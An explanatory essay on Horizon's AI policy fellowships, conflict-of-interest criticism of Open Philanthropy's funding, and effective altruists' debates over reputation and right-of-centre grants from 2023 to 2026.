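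Stretton's standard may be too strict. Open Philanthropy's 2021 announcement cited the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship as a precedent. That foundation has interests in health policy, but its fellowship would have little point if fellows could not work on health. Most philanthropic fellowships would fail the same test, since foundations tend to fund expertise in the subjects they care about. A defender of Horizon could reasonably reject the standard for that reason, but Horizon can't claim to meet it while it places AI specialists in offices that write AI law and depends on a funder with views about that law.

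### The shortage of technical staff

Defenders of the fellowships argue that government needs these experts and would otherwise go without them. Hardly anyone disputes the need. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and recommends Horizon, says that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs enter government. It quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, on the "relative lack of expertise in government", and Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

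Congress once had its own source of expertise in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995, after about 750 reports. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved its studies. The Government Accountability Office now has a science and technology team of more than a hundred people, which Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls "better than nothing". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying their boss wants "to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

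Without fellows, many congressional offices would ask technology companies for technical help. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, once had to assess a cybersecurity bill as a House aide, and nobody in Congress could answer technical questions about it. Moore went to a large technology company for help, which "made me deeply uncomfortable", Moore told Bordelon (2023) in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. This is a strong point in Horizon's favour, because an office without a philanthropically funded fellow may rely on a lobbyist instead.

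Both parties use the fellowship. By November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also recruited from the programme. Offices don't pay for fellows, so accepting one shows only that an office thinks the help is worth the trouble of managing it. Many fellows later get permanent jobs, which is better evidence that they are useful, because the employer then has to pay them.

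The count is much weaker evidence of independence. It would be good evidence against a charge that Horizon favours one party, but critics mainly charged that it favours one view of AI risk, which has supporters and opponents in both parties. An office may also want a fellow because it already shares the fellow's opinions. Cruz complained about the shortage and, without contradicting himself, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that outside-funded AI fellows might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders".

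TechCongress, one of the two schemes Levine and Zwetsloot likened Horizon to, differs from it in ways that bear on independence. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman first funded it, but it now refuses corporate donations and relies on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. It looks for people with a general interest in technology, and Moore called it "a red flag" when applicants say they only want to work on AI. Horizon instead seeks specialists in AI and biotechnology, the two technologies that most concerned Open Philanthropy. TechCongress also places equal numbers of fellows with each party, and its fifteen fellows for 2026 work on subjects ranging from AI and export controls to data privacy and energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

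The other comparison, with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), is awkward for Horizon. In 2023 the association added six AI fellows to its long-running programme at the suggestion of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money. Horizon also contributed, from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". The association said the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where they went. AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature* tells fellows that they are responsible to the host office and forbids "special considerations of any kind" for sponsors.

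These assurances are almost the same as Open Philanthropy's. Anyone who accepts them from Open Philanthropy but not from Microsoft has to explain why, and the most likely explanation is that Microsoft has more to gain. The argument is then about the funders' motives rather than their control over the fellows. Stretton, at least, was consistent and objected to the AAAS fellows as well. Stretton said most people would worry if large banks paid for staff on the committee that oversees banking.

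Several people who defend fellowships regard them as a poor substitute for permanent staff. Zwetsloot hoped for a day when fellowships "are no longer necessary". An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office had one of the AAAS fellows, called fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts but said more money for staff would reduce the need for them. Kosar pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress doesn't build up knowledge of its own. Two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress, but just under a third do.

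A publicly funded office would avoid the problem of private funders. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a modern Office of Technology Assessment would cost nearly $100 million a year, which is about 35 times the budget for Horizon's first cohort but very little for the federal government. Will (2026) reported in November, in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, that members of both parties are again trying to revive the office. Earlier attempts have failed, and until one succeeds, government offices that want a specialist will usually have to accept outside funding.

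### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. By November, senators had added it to their version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner presented the act as a possible example of Horizon's influence, because many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China.

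There is no evidence that the fellow shaped the bill. The fellow was in the office when its staff and Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, but it is unclear from the article whether the fellow was still there when Banks's staff drafted the Act. Banks may not have needed persuading. Many national security conservatives want to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons, and would want to do so even if effective altruism did not exist.

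If the fellow did help, Horizon could truthfully say that Banks decided what to introduce and the fellow followed instructions. Stretton would still object if Open Philanthropy had an interest in export controls, and Banks's authority over the fellow would not answer that objection. Whether Horizon's choice of fellow made a difference would depend on what the fellow believed before arriving and whom the office would otherwise have hired or consulted.

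Horizon's profiles offer firmer evidence that fellows work on the issue. One describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another says that a fellow at the Commerce Department's export control bureau studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. There is no such profile for Banks's fellow. The Senate's reporting rule wouldn't help, since it covers only who pays a fellow and how much. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had played a part.

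## How did effective altruists debate the damage to their reputation?

Most effective altruists had no part in choosing or paying the fellows, but Politico's article was about their movement too. Few of them seem to have discussed it in public. A thread about the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, drew eight comments, while a post there eight months later about cuts to Open Philanthropy's grants drew 143. Eight comments are too few to show what the movement as a whole thought, but people made several of the same arguments again later.

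### The October 2023 thread

Some commenters thought the article hostile and careless. One wrote that Politico had a history of covering the movement in bad faith and had held the critics it quoted to a much lower standard than the defenders. Venkatasubramanian had asked what the claims about long-term risk are based on, how likely they are to come true and how certain anyone is. Another commenter said that effective altruists had written at length on all three questions and that a few minutes of searching would have shown this.

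That complaint is not very strong, because someone could read everything effective altruists have written about AI risk and still doubt that it has much support. A third commenter came close to making this point, writing that GiveWell measures its charities' results very carefully, while the case for spending on AI safety consists of arguments, with hardly any measurement of impact.

Commenters were more receptive to the charge of a conflict of interest. One called it "a very reasonable thing to say", given the investments, board seats and marriage that Politico had described. This commenter believed Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for its senior staff's benefit, but did not think less trusting people were acting in bad faith. The commenter also had a "70% hunch" that Horizon would not look unusually risky beside the other companies and foundations that court congressional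 staff, and asked for evidence either way. Nobody in the thread supplied any, though Bordelon's December article on fellows paid for by Microsoft and other companies gives the hunch some support.

One commenter wondered how people who work on catastrophic risk could visibly cooperate with those who work on the harms of current models. Another blamed the movement's own writing, saying it was full of jargon and assumed that readers already accepted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas. This commenter wanted effective altruists to take public advocacy seriously. A third suggested search engine optimisation.

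### How the movement looked from Washington

In January 2024 Evan Gaensbauer, who had taken part in effective altruism since 2011, posted a list of nineteen articles, eleven of them from Politico. Gaensbauer thought the movement's members should know how Washington saw them, because policymakers read Politico and still understood little about the movement.

A newcomer to AI policy replied that the list might do harm. Many reporters already took effective altruism for a coordinated conspiracy, the newcomer argued, and a list of critical articles with guesses about the journalist's next steps could make it look like one. Gaensbauer thought people who believed in a conspiracy would keep believing in it anyway. Another commenter thought the only legitimate use for such a list was to prepare published replies, and asked who would read them. Gaensbauer was considering a reply and named the Forum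 as a likely place for it, though presumably few of Politico's readers would have seen it there.

Gaensbauer doubted that Bordelon was especially hostile to effective altruism, because Bordelon's articles about it were no more critical than those about other technology lobbies. Later in 2024 Bordelon wrote about a campaign led by IBM and Meta to persuade Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger. The person who shared that article on the Forum objected that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as "business as usual" but philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious".

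This seems only partly fair. Bordelon called the industry's campaign an "influence web", much as the earlier article had described a network. He reported that the campaign had already led key lawmakers to soften their language. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

Gaensbauer also posted the catalogue on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users overlap with effective altruists, but it does not seem to have started a debate there. LessWrong's users said more later in 2024, when they discussed Open Philanthropy itself. One wrote that Open Philanthropy staff's friendships with people at Anthropic might be a worse conflict of interest than money, which is close to what Politico's critics had said. Another thought Open Philanthropy was in a "lose-lose" position because it avoided anything that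 might look bad, yet many journalists and policy people still distrusted it. This commenter blamed some of the distrust on unfair campaigns and some on Open Philanthropy's habit of playing down how much one billionaire constrained its choices.

### Did concern for reputation change the grants?

Alexander Berger's post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) drew 143 comments. Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes", worth less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, and would not enter new causes by default. Commenters named wild animal welfare and the moral status of digital minds among the causes that would lose funding.

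Someone guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna objected to grants that would hurt their public reputation or were "weird" in ways that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz joined the discussion and at first agreed, then withdrew his agreement because readers had taken it to be about reputation alone. He said controversial grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money.

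Moskovitz gave the example of a group that he and Tuna had funded in 2019 for another purpose, and that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. People in the city blamed Moskovitz, who had not voted for Boudin, and a public correction helped only a little. He concluded that outsiders hold donors responsible for whatever their grantees do, no matter who made the decisions in between. If so, donors have good reason to be choosy about grantees.

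Moskovitz also said he would explain less. He felt that effective altruists used each new detail to start another argument, "so I'll choose to be less legible instead". His choice is understandable, since he was personally answering dozens of critics, but it fits poorly with the claim that philanthropy deserves trust because it is open about its grants.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, made the most serious accusation. He wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He thought policy groups that wanted its money would then avoid the right, making AI a partisan issue. Habryka had a stake in the matter because Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support.

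He repeated the wider argument in a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), and dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024. He said that a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted that the episode was "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to appear but sent a written response.

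Politico published its article during the period Habryka gave, but nobody in these exchanges appears to have blamed it for the change. Moskovitz's own examples were Boudin and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, had been the movement's other very large donor until the exchange collapsed in 2022.

### Habryka and Muehlhauser on right-of-centre grants

Muehlhauser answered criticisms of this kind in November 2024, in Forum posts collected as *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He wrote that nearly all the American policy work Open Philanthropy supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He considered work with conservatives "especially urgent and neglected" because most people in AI policy leaned left. He also said his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders.

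A reader, Jason, noticed that Muehlhauser had not said Good Ventures was one of them. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the limits were fuzzy and far narrower than Habryka had claimed. Another reader asked which kinds he meant and got no answer in the thread. Habryka was therefore right that a political limit existed, though he probably overstated it.

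He tried to test his claim by giving OpenAI's o1-preview model a list of 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2024. The model found none to a right-of-centre political organisation in the United States. It classed eleven, or about 4 per cent of the money, as left-of-centre policy work. These included grants to housing campaigns, plant-based food groups and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, though another user doubted that housing reform was either left-wing or right-wing. None of the eleven concerned AI, so the exercise helps little in judging the AI grants.

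The two men also disagreed about how much the limit mattered. Habryka said that Good Ventures provided 95 per cent or more of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so a project it refused would struggle to find money elsewhere. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, "including specifically for my team". He said Open Philanthropy advised more than twenty other donors on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year.

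These figures are compatible. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If that was 95 per cent of the total, other donors gave about $32 million, which is in the "tens of millions". Habryka also wanted to exclude money that donors would have given without the advice. He offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024 would exceed 90 per cent on that basis, but conceded that it might be substantially lower in AI governance, the field in dispute.

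Muehlhauser mainly argued that good projects were scarcer than money. "Millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available for right-of-centre work on AI risk, he wrote, but years of searching had turned up only a few projects that seemed good enough. Habryka did not believe this. He thought Muehlhauser's team had never met most of the people who could do the work, and that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged founders from trying.

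Few good proposals will arrive if conservatives with an interest in AI risk are rare, or if conservatives have heard that the largest donor won't pay for them. Muehlhauser's team would find it hard to tell from the number of proposals whether either explanation is right.

Both sides of the debate cited Horizon. Muehlhauser pointed to its fellows as proof that Good Ventures paid for work with Republicans, and Horizon's placements in Republican offices support this. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy funded bipartisan work, but suspected that Horizon kept its support partly by making few public statements and looking professional. He guessed that Horizon's funding might be at risk if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited Horizon, but not if the fellow became a prominent Democrat. He gave no evidence for this, and nobody has reported such a case.

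Effective altruists also argued about whether grantees can speak freely. Muehlhauser wrote that several regularly criticised the leading AI companies, and in January 2025 he posted about thirty examples from grantees and Open Philanthropy's own staff. Habryka noticed that at least one of the people on the list worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy did not appear to fund, and Muehlhauser admitted the mistake. Most of the list stood, and it is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money does not make people soften their criticism of the companies. But Habryka was more worried about criticism of Moskovitz and Good Ventures, which he guessed would hurt a group's chances of a grant, and the list did not address that.

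In December 2024 they discussed how quietly effective altruists had worked in Washington. Muehlhauser thought that most of the concrete progress against the worst risks, including the controls on chip exports, came from dozens of people who had worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". Habryka tentatively guessed that such work had done more harm than good, partly because people often could not be honest about their motives. He described some of it as "conspiratorial and secretive".

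Habryka also thought that President Biden's executive order had made AI risk partisan by mixing the danger of extinction with politically charged near-term issues. If he is right, following the 2023 advice to cooperate with people who work on present harms might please critics such as Venkatasubramanian but put off Republicans.

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would loosen its limits and consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. It did not regard this as a large change, because other donors could already fund such projects.

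### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By November 2025 the loudest critics were allies of the industry. That month David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest. Sacks also cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm.

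The polls are poor evidence that donors caused the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reason for doubt: most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, people would presumably be more afraid of extinction. Adelstein added that some rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". That is true, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's point that the money came from the top.

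Open Philanthropy's spokesperson did not dispute the sums, and said that technology had greatly improved human life, that leaders of both parties recognised the risks of AI, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

Other critics extended the charge from government staff to journalists. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed to a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The newspaper listed "We need to be able to sue AI companies" among the articles that followed. In 2023 the critics had feared that Open Philanthropy's money would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but an article with that headline seems unlikely to help either company.

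In July 2026 Caleb Watney took over Coefficient Giving's work on American AI policy from Muehlhauser. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Muehlhauser helped to recruit him and that Muehlhauser's team will concentrate on international policy. Watney also oversees government relations and a fund for economic growth. He came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that he co-founded and that Coefficient Giving supported from its early days. He had earlier worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats, and at the R Street Institute, which favours free markets.
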